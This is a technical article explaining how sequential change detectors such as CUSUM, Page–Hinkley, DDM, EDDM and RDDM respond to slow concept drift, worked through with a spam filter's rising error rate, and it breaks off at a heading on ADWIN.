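# Slow environmental drift that sequential change detectors miss

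## What is slow drift, and how does a detector decide to raise an alarm?

Concept drift is a change over time in the process that generates a model's data. For example, a spam filter trained on past messages may classify nine in ten correctly at first, then become less accurate as spammers change their wording. A sequential change detector is a statistical procedure for detecting such changes. It processes the filter's results one at a time and raises an alarm once the evidence of a change passes a set level. If the change is slow, the alarm can come late or not at all, and the filter keeps sorting mail with an outdated model.

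Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, credits the term "concept drift" to Schlimmer and Granger, who worked on learning from noisy data in 1986. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) gives the usual formal definition, which is that drift has occurred between two moments, t₀ and t₁, if the joint probability distribution p(X, y) differs between them. In a spam filter, X is the input (the text of a message) and y is the correct answer (spam or not). A run of odd messages does not count as drift if the distribution that produces them has not changed.

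Slow drift is a change spread over many steps, with each step's change small compared with the noise. Suppose the filter starts with an error rate of 10%, and the rate climbs by one percentage point every thousand messages. Each wrong call scores 1 and each right call scores 0. The drift speed v, the change in the mean per step, is then 0.00001. The noise σ, the standard deviation of a single observation, is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, or thirty thousand times v. The expected number of errors is about 10 in the first hundred messages, give or take 3 by chance, and rises by only 0.1 with each further hundred.

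Some drift doesn't affect the error rate. Gama and colleagues call concept drift "real" when the right answer to a given input changes, and "virtual" when the mix of inputs changes. If the filter starts to receive more newsletters and handles them as well as everything else, its inputs have drifted but its error rate stays the same. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) therefore argue in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* that a model's losses are a poor basis for monitoring drift in general. This objection matters less to someone who only cares about the consequences of wrong decisions.

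### Abrupt, incremental and gradual drift

In abrupt drift, the new distribution replaces the old one in a single step. In incremental drift, the distribution passes through many intermediate states. In gradual drift, in the narrower sense, the data alternate between the old and new distributions without intermediate states, and the new one appears more and more often. Gama and colleagues give the example of replacing a plant's sensor with one that has a different calibration for abrupt drift, and a sensor that slowly wears out for incremental drift. Their example of gradual drift is a reader who moves from news about dwellings to news about holiday homes but keeps returning to the old interest for a while.

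*Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (2018) distinguishes incremental drift from gradual drift mathematically. In incremental drift, the parameters of the distribution change by an increment at each step, so θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + Δθₜ. In gradual drift, each example comes from the new distribution with probability αₜ, which rises from 0 to 1 over the transition.

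Papers use "gradual" for both. Žliobaitė complained of this in 2010. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, drew several patterns of change and found that existing definitions did not determine which were gradual. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) still treats "incremental or gradual drift" as a single type, and Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, report that some authors classify incremental drift as gradual. So a claim that a detector copes with gradual drift means little unless the reader checks what data it was tested on.

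The two kinds of drift can still produce streams of right-or-wrong results with the same distribution. Suppose the old regime has a 10% error rate and the new one 20%, and each message comes independently from the new regime with probability α. The chance of an error is then 0.10 + 0.10α. If α rises steadily from 0 to 1 over ten thousand messages, the stream of errors has the same distribution as in the running example, and no detector given only that stream could tell them apart. The streams differ when the regimes alternate in long blocks, because the error rate then jumps between 10% and 20% instead of rising gradually.

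Webb and colleagues proposed measuring drift instead of just naming it. They define magnitude as the distance between the starting and ending distributions, duration as the time between them, and rate as how fast the distribution is changing at a given moment. Over the filter's first ten thousand messages, the drift in its error rate has a magnitude of ten percentage points, a duration of ten thousand messages and a constant rate of one point per thousand messages. An abrupt jump from 10% to 20% has the same magnitude, so magnitude alone is a poor guide to how hard a drift is to detect.

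### The parts of a detector

Sequential detectors differ a good deal in their arithmetic but share four parts.

The stream is the sequence of numbers the detector receives. For the filter, it is the record of 0s and 1s, which exists only if somebody reports the misfiled messages. Bayram and colleagues name this need for quick feedback as the main weakness of error-based detection. Gama and colleagues note that the input can also be the residual of any predictor, which is the difference between the forecast and the outcome.

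The stream may also be the prediction error of an agent's own model. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) trained simulated robots to walk and run, and gave each a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The stream was the squared difference between the predicted and actual states. Hong then added an error to the robots' velocity readings that grew with every step, like a sensor drifting out of calibration.

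The reference is what the detector treats as normal. It can be a fixed value such as 10%, a running average, or an older window of data. The statistic measures the evidence that recent observations depart from the reference. In CUSUM and the Page–Hinkley test, it is a running total of each observation's excess over the reference, minus a small tolerance k at each step. Other detectors compare the averages of older and newer data.

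The threshold h is the amount of evidence that triggers the alarm. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning under Concept Drift* that a measured difference is meaningless for detection without a significance test, since noise and unlucky samples also produce differences. The threshold therefore has to be high enough that noise alone seldom reaches it.

### Why not lower the threshold?

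Lowering a detector's threshold makes it respond faster to a change, but can also cause false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a simulated stream whose mean moves from 0 to 0.1 at step 500, with a noise of 1. A threshold of 2 gives an alarm 60 steps after the change, while a threshold of 1 gives a false alarm at step 112.

The false-alarm run length is the average number of steps until an alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of steps from the start of the change to the alarm. Ideally, the false-alarm run length is long and the detection delay is short, but raising the threshold lengthens both.

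A run length is only an average, so a long one doesn't rule out an early false alarm. False alarms on a steady stream arrive more or less at random, so a detector with a run length of ten thousand messages has roughly a 63% chance of at least one false alarm within the first ten thousand. Some designers therefore limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, which often makes detection slower, as *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes.

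For an abrupt change between two known distributions, Xie and colleagues give the smallest achievable detection delay as about |log α| / D when false alarms are rare. Here α is the false-alarm rate (one divided by the run length), and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data from the new distribution can be distinguished from data from the old one. For a normal distribution whose mean shifts by Δ, D equals Δ²/2σ². Raising the run length from a thousand steps to a million therefore only doubles the delay, but halving the shift quadruples it. Under this rule, slow drift has a long delay because its shift starts from zero, so the first steps provide almost no evidence.

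Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, warns that false alarms can lead to alarm fatigue, in which engineers come to ignore the monitor or switch it off. Singh ran several common tests daily for 30 simulated days without any drift. The population stability index, a histogram comparison popular in credit scoring, raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, and on fewer than two days on average with batches of 200. Singh also reports that stricter thresholds reduce both false alarms and sensitivity to small or gradual drift. This claim is less well supported, because for all three tests that Singh ran with a stricter threshold, the appendix lists the same false-alarm counts as with the standard one at batch sizes of 50 to 200.

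*What Changed?* (2026) set a harsher test by tuning each detector to raise no false alarms on streams without drift, then running it on drifting streams. Page–Hinkley met the requirement only at a threshold so high that it missed every drift in SEA, a standard synthetic benchmark. DDM, which compares a classifier's error rate with its best past value, raised false alarms at every setting tried. ADWIN, which compares older and newer stretches of data, missed 60% of the SEA drifts. Few operators would insist on zero false alarms, so these results show an extreme of the trade-off between false alarms and missed drifts, not typical performance.

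In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) found that their CUSUM monitor missed small rises in the error rate even when they allowed some false alarms. With a low threshold, it reliably caught abrupt rises of more than 15 points, but false alarms became prohibitive as soon as the stream contained some baseline errors. When false alarms were kept to an acceptable level, the monitor could not detect rises below 12 points. That limit is not general, because their classifier kept relearning, which cut the signal short. Still, the filter in the running example would need twelve thousand messages to drift by 12 points.

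### Late alarms, missing alarms and what they cost

An average delay covers only the alarms that happened. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, leave missed drifts out of their delay measure and tell readers to consider it together with the share of drifts detected. They also count an alarm as correct if it comes within a set time after the transition has ended. This rule is reasonable for a short transition, but a detector could raise no alarm until a very long one had ended and still get full credit for detection. Their benchmark of 14 detectors covers abrupt and gradual drift but not incremental drift.

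Hong's experiment shows how easily a late detection can be mistaken for a permanent miss. As the drift got faster, detection rates rose from almost 0% to almost 100% over a narrow range of speeds, and Hong describes drift below that range as absorbed into normal variation. But each episode lasted at most 700 steps after the drift began. The main detector compared recent surprise with a fixed baseline from before the drift, and the corruption kept growing, so some of those misses might have become late alarms in a longer episode.

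In one environment, more time would not have helped. Hopper, a one-legged robot, fell on average 25 steps after a moderate drift began, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. Hopper is unstable and fell in about half the episodes even when there was almost no drift, but the drift clearly made it fall sooner.

For the filter, the harm builds up less noticeably. At step i after the drift began, the expected error rate exceeds the old one by vi. Adding this up over n steps gives the accumulated excess error, v(1 + 2 + … + n), or very nearly vn²/2. These are the errors beyond those that the old rate would have produced.

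| Messages since the drift began | Error rate | Accumulated excess errors | Typical chance swing in the error count at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11% | 5 | 9 |
| 2,000 | 12% | 20 | 13 |
| 5,000 | 15% | 125 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 20% | 500 | 30 |

After a thousand messages, the drift has caused five extra errors, fewer than chance alone commonly adds or removes. The excess grows with the square of time, so after ten thousand messages it reaches five hundred. Doubling the delay before an alarm therefore quadruples the excess, whereas after an abrupt jump it would only double it.

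Slower drift does not necessarily cause fewer excess errors before the alarm. If the drift runs at half the speed and the alarm takes twice as long, the excess is (v/2)(2n)²/2 = vn², double what it was. The excess avoids rising only if the delay grows by a factor of no more than √2 (about 1.4). This rule assumes that the error rate rises linearly and that every error matters equally. It stops applying once the error rate levels off, because the excess then grows in proportion to time.

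Slow drift escapes detection in three ways. First, the evidence can be too weak relative to the noise to reach the threshold soon, as in the table's first row. Second, the reference can move with the drift. Song (2026) notes in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* that a rolling reference no longer shows any discrepancy once it has caught up with a change. Third, the system can alter what it observes, as when a filter's blocking decisions change which messages spammers send next.

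## How long does slow drift go unnoticed by CUSUM and the Page–Hinkley test?

If the spam filter's error rate climbs by one percentage point every thousand messages, CUSUM with typical software settings raises an alarm after about 3,700 messages. If the rate climbs a hundred times more slowly, CUSUM takes about 82,000 messages to raise an alarm, and the filter makes five times as many extra errors in the meantime. The Page–Hinkley test takes even longer when it has little data from before the drift.

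### How CUSUM adds up evidence

E. S. Page, a statistician at the University of Cambridge, published CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum") in 1954 as a method for industrial inspection. The version that looks for a rise in the mean keeps a single number S, which starts at 0 and changes with each observation xₜ:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − p₀ − k)

Here p₀ is a fixed reference and k is the tolerance. The alarm comes when Sₜ ≥ h.

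For the filter, let p₀ = 0.10, k = 0.005 and h = 50. Each correct result (x = 0) lowers S by 0.105, though never below 0, and each error (x = 1) raises it by 0.895. If the first six results are right, wrong, right, right, wrong and right, S takes the values 0, 0.895, 0.790, 0.685, 1.580 and 1.475. Reaching 50 would then take 55 errors in a row. At an error rate of 10.5%, the rises and falls cancel out on average, so S tends to climb only if the rate is higher.

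Without the floor at zero, the total would fall by an average of 0.005 per message while the filter worked normally. After 100,000 messages it would be near −500, and a later drift would have to raise it all the way back to zero before it could trigger an alarm.

The tolerance k keeps small fluctuations from adding up, because deviations smaller than k make the total fall (*NOMAD*, 2025). In quality control, k is usually half the smallest shift that engineers want to catch quickly, according to *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025). A tolerance of 0.005 therefore suits a rise from 10% to 11%. The engineers then choose the threshold h to get the false-alarm run length they want.

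After an abrupt jump of size Δ, S gains Δ − k per step on average, so the delay is about h/(Δ − k). A jump from 10% to 20% takes about 530 messages to detect, and a jump to 11% takes 10,000. For a jump to 10.5%, the formula gives no finite delay.

*Comparison of the Cuscore, GLRT and CUSUM Control Charts* (Han and Tsung, 2005) cites earlier proofs that CUSUM is the optimal test for an abrupt shift of exactly the size its tolerance assumes. Those proofs don't cover a shift that starts at zero and grows.

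### The delay for a steady slide

Suppose the error rate starts to rise by v per message. After i messages it exceeds the reference by vi, and the average change in S is vi − k. This is negative until i reaches k/v, so on average nothing accumulates before then.

After that point the gains grow steadily. A further n messages add v + 2v + … + nv, or about vn²/2, which reaches h when n = √(2h/v). The total delay is therefore about

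k/v + √(2h/v)

The first term is the time the drift needs to outgrow the tolerance, and the second is the time S needs to climb to the threshold. With k = 0.005 and h = 50, the results are:

| Drift speed v | Messages until the drift exceeds k | Messages until the alarm | Error rate at the alarm | Accumulated excess errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 500 | 3,700 | 13.7% | 67 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 5,000 | 15,000 | 11.5% | 112 |
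| 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 82,000 | 10.8% | 333 |

The slowest drift has the lowest error rate at the time of the alarm, but it costs the most. Putting the delay into the formula for accumulated excess error, vn²/2, shows why. The excess at the alarm is

h + k√(2h/v) + k²/(2v)

The first term, 50 errors here, is the amount S must accumulate to raise an alarm. The other two terms count errors that the drift caused but the tolerance cancelled. They total 17 errors at v = 10⁻⁵ and 283 at v = 10⁻⁷. For very slow drift the last term dominates, so halving the speed nearly doubles the number of errors the drift causes before the alarm.

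With no tolerance at all, the delay would be √(2h/v) and the excess would be h at every speed.

### What noise changes

These delays describe the average path and ignore noise, which makes real alarms come earlier. S can't go below zero, but noise can push it up, so it is usually above zero before any drift begins. With the filter's noise of 0.3, S averages about σ²/(2k) = 9 on a steady stream, so drift has less to add before S reaches the alarm threshold.

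Chance affects the timing of an alarm more when S climbs for longer. At v = 10⁻⁵, S climbs for about 3,200 messages, and chance typically moves a running total by 17 in that time, a third of the threshold. At v = 10⁻⁷, S climbs for about 32,000 messages, and chance typically moves the total by 53, more than the threshold. Many alarms would therefore come well before 82,000 messages, and their timing would vary widely.

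Noise is also the reason for having a tolerance. If S falls by m per step on average, treating it as a continuous random walk gives a mean time to reach the threshold of about

(σ²/2m²)(eᵃ − 1 − a), where a = 2mh/σ²

On a steady stream, m equals k, and the formula gives a false-alarm run length of about 450,000 messages for the filter. With no tolerance, the run length is (h/σ)², or about 28,000 messages. The operator would have to raise the threshold from 50 to about 200 to get back to 450,000.

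That trade improves on the original settings only for the slowest drift in the table, and does worse at the two faster speeds. On the average path, a test with no tolerance and a threshold of 200 gives its alarm after about 6,300, 20,000 and 63,000 messages at the three speeds, with 200 excess errors each time. The best tolerance depends on how fast the environment drifts, so an operator who doesn't know the speed can't choose it in advance.

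### Control-chart studies of linear trends

Quality engineers studied this problem decades ago, because tools wear and machines slip out of adjustment gradually. Their control charts plot a statistic over time against an alarm limit. In *The Performance of Control Charts and Cusums Under Linear Trend*, Bissell (1984) pointed out that the behaviour of these charts after a step change was well documented, although real alarms often result from gradual change. Bissell computed run lengths for several charts, including CUSUM, when the mean drifts at a constant rate. A one-page follow-up (Bissell, 1986) may contain corrections and is worth checking before using the original figures.

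*Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (Aerne, Champ and Rigdon, 1991) widened the comparison to five schemes. The first was the Shewhart chart, which tests each observation separately and gives an alarm if one is extreme enough. The second was a Shewhart chart with "runs rules", which also respond to patterns across several observations. The other three were a generalized chart, CUSUM and the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which averages the data with the most weight on recent values.

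Engineers also have an accurate numerical method for computing the EWMA's run lengths under linear drift, and tables of its best smoothing weights and alarm limits. *Average Run Lengths for Cumulative Sum Control Charts Under Linear Trend* (Gan, 1996) examines CUSUM's run lengths under the same kind of drift.

Zou, Liu and Wang (2009) report in *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes* that researchers came to recommend EWMA and CUSUM charts for drift. In their own comparison, though, a test designed for linear trends did best when false alarms were very rare. Even if a CUSUM is a good choice of chart, one with settings meant for abrupt shifts may still be slow to catch gradual drift. Han and Tsung's simulated CUSUM, for example, had a tolerance of half a standard deviation, which would be 15 percentage points for the filter.

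### Drift that levels off below the tolerance

The delay formula assumes that the error rate keeps rising. If it instead drifts from 10% to 10.4% and stays there, the excess of 0.004 is smaller than the tolerance of 0.005, so S still falls by 0.001 per message on average. The test is then not expected to raise an alarm, however fast the error rate rose, and the filter keeps making about 4,000 extra errors per million messages.

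Noise will eventually carry S over any finite threshold, but the wait depends heavily on how high the threshold is. The random-walk approximation gives these average waits, counted from the time the error rate settles and with S starting at zero:

| Error rate settles at | Average wait with h = 50 | Average wait with h = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no drift) | 450,000 | 120 million |
| 10.2% | 113,000 | 3.5 million |
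| 10.4% | 40,000 | 250,000 |
| 12% | 3,100 | 6,400 |

Doubling the threshold roughly doubles the time to an alarm at 12%, but multiplies it by about thirty at 10.2%. Han and Tsung proved that this pattern holds for normally distributed data whose mean changes and then settles. The time to an alarm grows in proportion to the threshold if the mean settles above the tolerance, and exponentially if it settles below.

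Simulations show that CUSUM can quickly detect a drift smaller than its tolerance if the operator accepts frequent false alarms. The chart had a tolerance of 0.5 standard deviations and averaged 870 steps before a false alarm. The alarm came after 94 steps on average when the mean settled at about 0.31 standard deviations, and after 325 steps when it settled at 0.125.

At an error rate of 10.2%, the filter's CUSUM gives an alarm about four times as often as it would with no drift. An alarm after 100,000 messages is some evidence of a change, but a false alarm in that time would not be surprising.

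### Page–Hinkley and its moving reference

The Page–Hinkley test is CUSUM under another name, usually computed against a different reference. Franck and colleagues note that the name, which refers to Page and to a 1971 paper by Hinkley, is typical of work on concept drift, while the quality control literature often cites Page's paper but not Hinkley's. The usual Page–Hinkley formula lets the total fall below zero and raises an alarm when the total exceeds its lowest value so far by h.

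The two forms are equivalent when they use the same reference. In the six-message example, the total without a floor is −0.105, 0.790, 0.685, 0.580, 1.475 and 1.370. Subtracting the lowest value, −0.105, gives the same six numbers as before.

The practical difference is in how the reference value, p₀, is chosen. In quality control, it is a target or an estimate from a preliminary set of data. Franck and colleagues found that in work on concept drift, it is most often the average of all observations so far, including the current one. Using this average means nobody has to know the normal error rate in advance, but the average drifts along with the error rate.

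The effect is largest when the drift starts at the same time as the monitoring. After n messages the error rate has risen by vn, while the average of all the data has risen by vn/2. The gap between them is only half the drift, so the test responds as CUSUM would to a drift of half the speed. Replacing v with v/2 in the earlier formula gives a delay of

2k/v + √(4h/v)

At v = 10⁻⁶, the drift goes undetected for about 24,000 messages, compared with 15,000 for a fixed reference. The excess error accumulated before detection is about 290, compared with 112 for the fixed reference.

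A stable history before the drift reduces the problem. If the test has already processed N messages at the old error rate, the gap after n more is vn(2N + n)/(2N + 2n), which is close to the full drift, vn, when N is much larger than n. With a history of 100,000 messages and v = 10⁻⁶, the alarm comes after about 15,500 more messages, almost as soon as with a fixed reference.

But *Page-Hinkley Test for Change Detection*, a version of the test for the programming language R, erases that history by restarting both the average and the total after each alarm. If the drift continues, the test then measures it against a new average that starts at the already raised error rate. A false alarm in the middle of a slow drift has the same effect.

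A moving reference can also prevent an alarm that a fixed reference would raise late. Suppose the drift and the monitoring start together, and the error rate climbs from 10% to 11% over ten thousand messages and then stays there. With a fixed reference, S gains 12.5 by the end of the climb and then 0.005 per message, so the alarm comes after 17,500 messages. With a running average as the reference, the gap between the error rate and the average peaks at half a percentage point, exactly the tolerance, and then shrinks as the average catches up. Ignoring random variation, S never grows. The same holds for any drift that begins with the monitoring and levels off at no more than 2k above its starting point.

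Even an abrupt jump can go undetected this way if the history is short. After a jump from 10% to 11%, the gap starts at 0.01 and shrinks as new data enter the average. S reaches 50 on the average path only if the test had processed at least 26,000 messages before the jump. With a fixed reference, the same jump produces an alarm after 10,000 messages, regardless of the history.

### What the software computes

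River, a Python library for machine learning on streaming data, includes a Page–Hinkley detector. Its documentation describes the detector as an implementation of the CUSUM control chart, according to *Quickest Detection with Rough Path Signatures* (2026). Minato and colleagues, who used River 0.23, report that the detector checks for a change at every step and by default looks for both rises and falls in the mean.

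The R version follows the code of scikit-multiflow and, unlike Page's formula, multiplies the old total by a forgetting factor α of 0.9999 before each new observation. The forgetting factor doesn't affect the reference, which remains the plain average of all data since the last restart. By default, CapyMOA's *PageHinkley*, another current implementation, uses the same forgetting factor, a tolerance of 0.005 and a threshold of 50, and it raises no alarms during the first 30 observations.

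When the total is near 50, a loss of 0.01% per step amounts to 0.005 per message, as much as the tolerance. In the R version, the error rate must therefore stay more than 0.01, or one percentage point, above the running average to bring the total to 50 on average. A smaller gap triggers an alarm only by chance.

For a drift that starts with the monitoring, the average path gives these delays:

| Drift speed v | CUSUM, fixed reference | Page–Hinkley, no forgetting | Page–Hinkley, α = 0.9999 |
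|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 3,700 | 5,500 | 5,800 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 15,000 | 24,000 | 28,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 82,000 | 145,000 | 210,000 |

At the slowest drift speed, the default forgetting factor raises the accumulated excess error from about 1,050 to 2,200. With a fixed reference and no forgetting, it would be 333. Franck and colleagues came across the 0.9999 default in scikit-multiflow and wrote that it was unclear how any forgetting factor would be used.

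Forgetting also makes the two forms of the test no longer equivalent. *Drift-Aware RL-based Wavelet Denoising for Network-Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2026) defines a Page–Hinkley total with a forgetting factor and a running minimum in place of the floor at zero. With α = 1 this is the classical test. With α = 0.9999 and a tolerance of 0.005, the total on a steady stream settles around −50 instead of near zero. A lasting gap of just over 0.005 can then lift it by 50, which is half the gap that the R version needs. This version is more sensitive, but noise like the filter's typically moves its total by about 21 in either direction, so the total's distance from its lowest value can exceed 50 without any drift. Two Page–Hinkley programs with identical default settings can therefore behave quite differently.

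Menelaus, another Python library, has no forgetting factor but multiplies the threshold by the running average. Its default threshold is 20, so at an error rate of 10% the alarm level is 2, and three errors in a row can reach it. The alarm level also rises with the error rate, which makes upward drift harder to detect.

None of these defaults accounts for noise in the stream. Quality engineers usually express both k and h as multiples of the standard deviation, whereas Franck and colleagues found little or no discussion of variation in the concept drift literature. A threshold of 50 is about 167 standard deviations for the filter's errors. CapyMOA's usage example has 2,000 values, with random 0s and 1s in the first half and random whole numbers from 4 to 7 in the second. The same threshold is 100 standard deviations for the first half and about 45 for the second. The detector gives its first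 alarm 15 steps after the jump and a false alarm 671 steps after that.

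## How do DDM and ADWIN respond to slow drift?

DDM and ADWIN use the data to calculate how large a rise in the error rate must be before chance is an unlikely explanation, so the operator doesn't have to supply the normal error rate or the threshold counted in errors that CUSUM requires. Under slow drift, the longer a spam filter has worked well, the later DDM raises an alarm, because it averages all the data since its last reset. ADWIN is hardly slowed by a longer history, but it deletes old data once it detects a change and so loses its record of the original error rate.

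### DDM step by step

Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced DDM, the Drift Detection Method, for classifiers that receive examples one at a time and soon learn whether each answer was right. DDM tracks the error rate p over all examples since the last reset. It also tracks the standard error of p, which after i examples is s = √(p(1 − p)/i). This is roughly how far chance moves p. After each example, DDM takes these steps:

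1. It updates p and s.
2. If p + s is lower than at any time since the reset, it stores the current values as p_min and s_min.
3. If p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min, it issues a warning and starts to save examples.
4. If p + s reaches p_min + 3s_min, it raises the alarm. A new model learns from the examples saved since the warning, and the record starts again from zero.

If the error rate falls back after a warning, DDM treats the warning as false and carries on.

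Suppose the filter has made 1,000 errors in 10,000 messages, so p = 0.10 and s = 0.003. If p + s has never been lower than its current value of 0.103, the warning level is 0.106 and the alarm level is 0.109. While s stays near 0.003, p only has to reach about 10.3% for a warning and 10.6% for an alarm. The alarm rule uses three standard errors, but p needs to rise by only about two because s is also added to p on the other side of the comparison.

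DDM's stored minimum suits a model that is still learning. Gama and colleagues assume that a learner's error rate falls as it sees more examples from a stationary distribution, and the minimum falls with it. The minimum can't rise when the error rate does, so in this respect it is a more stable reference than the running average in a Page–Hinkley test that uses one.

The paper gives confidence levels of 95% for the warning and 99% for the alarm. Those levels apply to a single comparison, but DDM makes a new one after every example, so they are a poor guide to how often false alarms occur over a long run. On a steady stream, s and the random variation in p both shrink in proportion to 1/√i. The chance of a false alarm between messages 1,000 and 2,000 is therefore about the same as between messages 100,000 and 200,000. False alarms become rarer as the record grows, but real changes also become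 harder to detect.

### How a long history dilutes the drift

Suppose the filter has processed N messages at a steady error rate, and p + s is at its minimum when the drift begins. The standard error at that moment is σ/√N. After n more messages, the drift has caused about vn²/2 extra errors. DDM spreads them over the whole record, so p rises by about vn²/(2N) if n is much smaller than N. Setting this equal to two standard errors, 2σ/√N, gives the delay:

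n ≈ √(4σ√N/v)

Reading the alarm rule as a rise of three standard errors would change the 4 to a 6 and overestimate the delay by 22%.

The formula also gives the number of extra errors accumulated by the time of the alarm, which is vn²/2 = 2σ√N whatever the speed of the drift. Since σ√N is the typical chance swing in the number of errors over N messages, DDM in effect waits until the extra errors reach twice that swing. The swing grows with the length of the record, so more extra errors can accumulate before the alarm when the record is long.

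The next table shows the effect on the filter when its error rate rises by one percentage point per thousand messages. The figures come from solving the alarm rule directly, because n is not always much smaller than N. Like the earlier CUSUM delays, they are calculated for the average path, leaving out noise.

| Stable messages before the drift | Messages until DDM's alarm | Error rate at the alarm | Accumulated excess errors |
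|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 16.0% | 180 |
| 10,000 | 4,300 | 14.3% | 92 |
| 100,000 | 6,400 | 16.4% | 205 |
| 1,000,000 | 11,000 | 21.0% | 605 |
| 10,000,000 | 19,500 | 29.5% | 1,900 |

CUSUM with a fixed reference detects the drift after 3,700 messages and 67 excess errors in every row. DDM comes closest to this after a moderate history. With no history, DDM has to set its minimum during the drift. The running average keeps rising while the standard error falls, and their sum is lowest after about 970 messages. The standard error is still nearly one percentage point then, so DDM's allowance of three standard errors is large.

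DDM's delay in detecting slow drift grows with the fourth root of N, so a history 100 times longer makes the delay only about three times longer. By the same reasoning, the delay for an abrupt jump of size Δ is 2σ√N/Δ, which grows with the square root of N. Dilution therefore lengthens the delay by a larger factor for abrupt changes than for slow drift. After a million stable messages, DDM takes about 6,000 messages to detect a jump from 10% to 20%, while CUSUM would need about 530.

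DDM still raises an alarm in these cases, but late. Its stored minimum stays fixed while p, the running error rate, keeps moving towards the new error rate even if the drift stops. Suppose the filter has a history of 100,000 messages and its error rate settles at 10.4%. If errors arrive at the expected rate, DDM raises the alarm after about 124,000 more messages, with around 500 excess errors. Only a rise of less than 3σ/√N, about 0.28 percentage points here, stays below the alarm level permanently.

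### What the new model learns from

Slow drift also affects what happens after DDM's alarm. A warning needs a rise of one standard error and an alarm needs two, so the warning comes about 71% of the way through the delay. If the filter has processed 100,000 stable messages, DDM gives its warning after about 4,500 drifting messages and its alarm after 6,400. The replacement model then learns from the 1,900 messages in between, which all arrived partway through the drift. If the drift continues, the new model is already slightly out of date when it comes into use.

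After an abrupt change, the same procedure gives a much cleaner training set. Gama and colleagues mostly tested abrupt changes, using eight artificial datasets with 1,000 examples from each version of the problem. In SINE1, where the two classes swap places, a neural network's final error rate was 48.9% without DDM and 1.9% with it.

Only one of the eight datasets, CIRCLES, represented gradual drift. The boundary between its classes was a circle that took four successive positions, growing and moving to the right. On CIRCLES, DDM cut a decision tree's error rate from 20.5% to 10.9%, but a neural network's fell only from 23.3% to 22.5%, and that of a perceptron, a simpler linear model, rose very slightly. The circle changed after at most 1,000 examples, so this test could not show the effect of a long stable history.

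Gama and colleagues also ran DDM on 45,312 half-hourly records from the electricity market in New South Wales. A decision tree trained on the data that DDM selected had an error rate of 10.4% on the last day, compared with 18.7% for a tree trained on all the data. The 10.4% rate matched the best result from an exhaustive search over starting dates for the training data. This shows that DDM chose useful training data, but its detection delay is unknown because nobody knows when the market drifted, or whether it did.

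### EDDM: the distance between errors

In 2006, Manuel Baena-García and colleagues proposed EDDM, the Early Drift Detection Method, to detect gradual drift better than DDM while still responding well to abrupt changes. EDDM tracks the number of examples between consecutive errors, which shrinks as a classifier gets worse.

EDDM's rule resembles DDM's, but it stores a maximum instead of a minimum. According to scikit-multiflow's documentation page *skmultiflow.drift detection.EDDM*, the method keeps a running average p′ of the distance between errors and its standard deviation s′, and stores the highest value that p′ + 2s′ has reached. It gives a warning when the current value falls below 95% of that maximum and an alarm below 90%. Menelaus computes the same ratio. datadriftR's *EDDM*, written for R, starts testing only after 30 errors.

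At an error rate of 10%, the filter's errors are 10 messages apart on average, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. The statistic is therefore about 29, and the detector raises an alarm when it falls below 26.

The average distance between errors, which EDDM tracks, is almost exactly the number of messages divided by the number of errors, or 1/p, so it carries nearly the same information as DDM's error rate. EDDM raises an alarm when this distance falls by a fixed percentage, while the change needed to trigger DDM shrinks as the record grows. For the filter, EDDM needs the smaller change during roughly the first 3,000 messages, and this advantage lasts longer when errors are rarer. A model with a 1% error rate and a record of 1,000 examples would have to get about 63% worse to trigger DDM.

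This early sensitivity can cause false alarms. After 30 errors, chance typically moves the average distance between errors by 17%, more than the change that EDDM looks for. A lucky run of widely spaced errors can push up the maximum, and EDDM then treats the return to normal as drift.

With a long history, dilution affects EDDM even more than DDM. After 100,000 stable messages, the filter's drift would lower the statistic by 10%, enough to trigger an alarm, only after about 20,000 more messages, by which time the error rate would be 30%. If chance early in the record had left the maximum 5% too high, the alarm would come after about 13,000 messages, compared with 6,400 for DDM. EDDM therefore helps with slow drift mainly when the history is short or errors are rare.

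### RDDM: shortening the record

*RDDM* (Barros, Cabral and colleagues, 2017) describes the Reactive Drift Detection Method, which keeps DDM's statistics but periodically rebuilds them from recent data so that the record doesn't grow too long. The default settings in *module change_detection.tornado.rddm* (Haug, 2022) allow a record of 40,000 examples before the method rebuilds its statistics from the latest 7,000. They also lower the alarm level from 3 standard errors to 2.258 and limit a warning to 1,400 examples.

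With these settings, a filter that has been stable for years behaves like one with a history of 7,000 to 40,000 messages. Its drift of one point per thousand messages would trigger an alarm after roughly 3,200 to 4,200 messages, but the lower level would also cause some additional false alarms.

But RDDM may never raise an alarm for a slower drift. Suppose the error rate rises by one percentage point per 100,000 messages. Over the 40,000 messages a record can hold, it rises by 0.4 percentage points, and on the average path p + s doesn't reach the warning level. RDDM then rebuilds its statistics from the latest 7,000 messages and takes the raised error rate as its starting point. The same thing happens in each subsequent record. Plain DDM would raise a late alarm for this drift because it keeps its earlier minimum.

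### How ADWIN chooses its window

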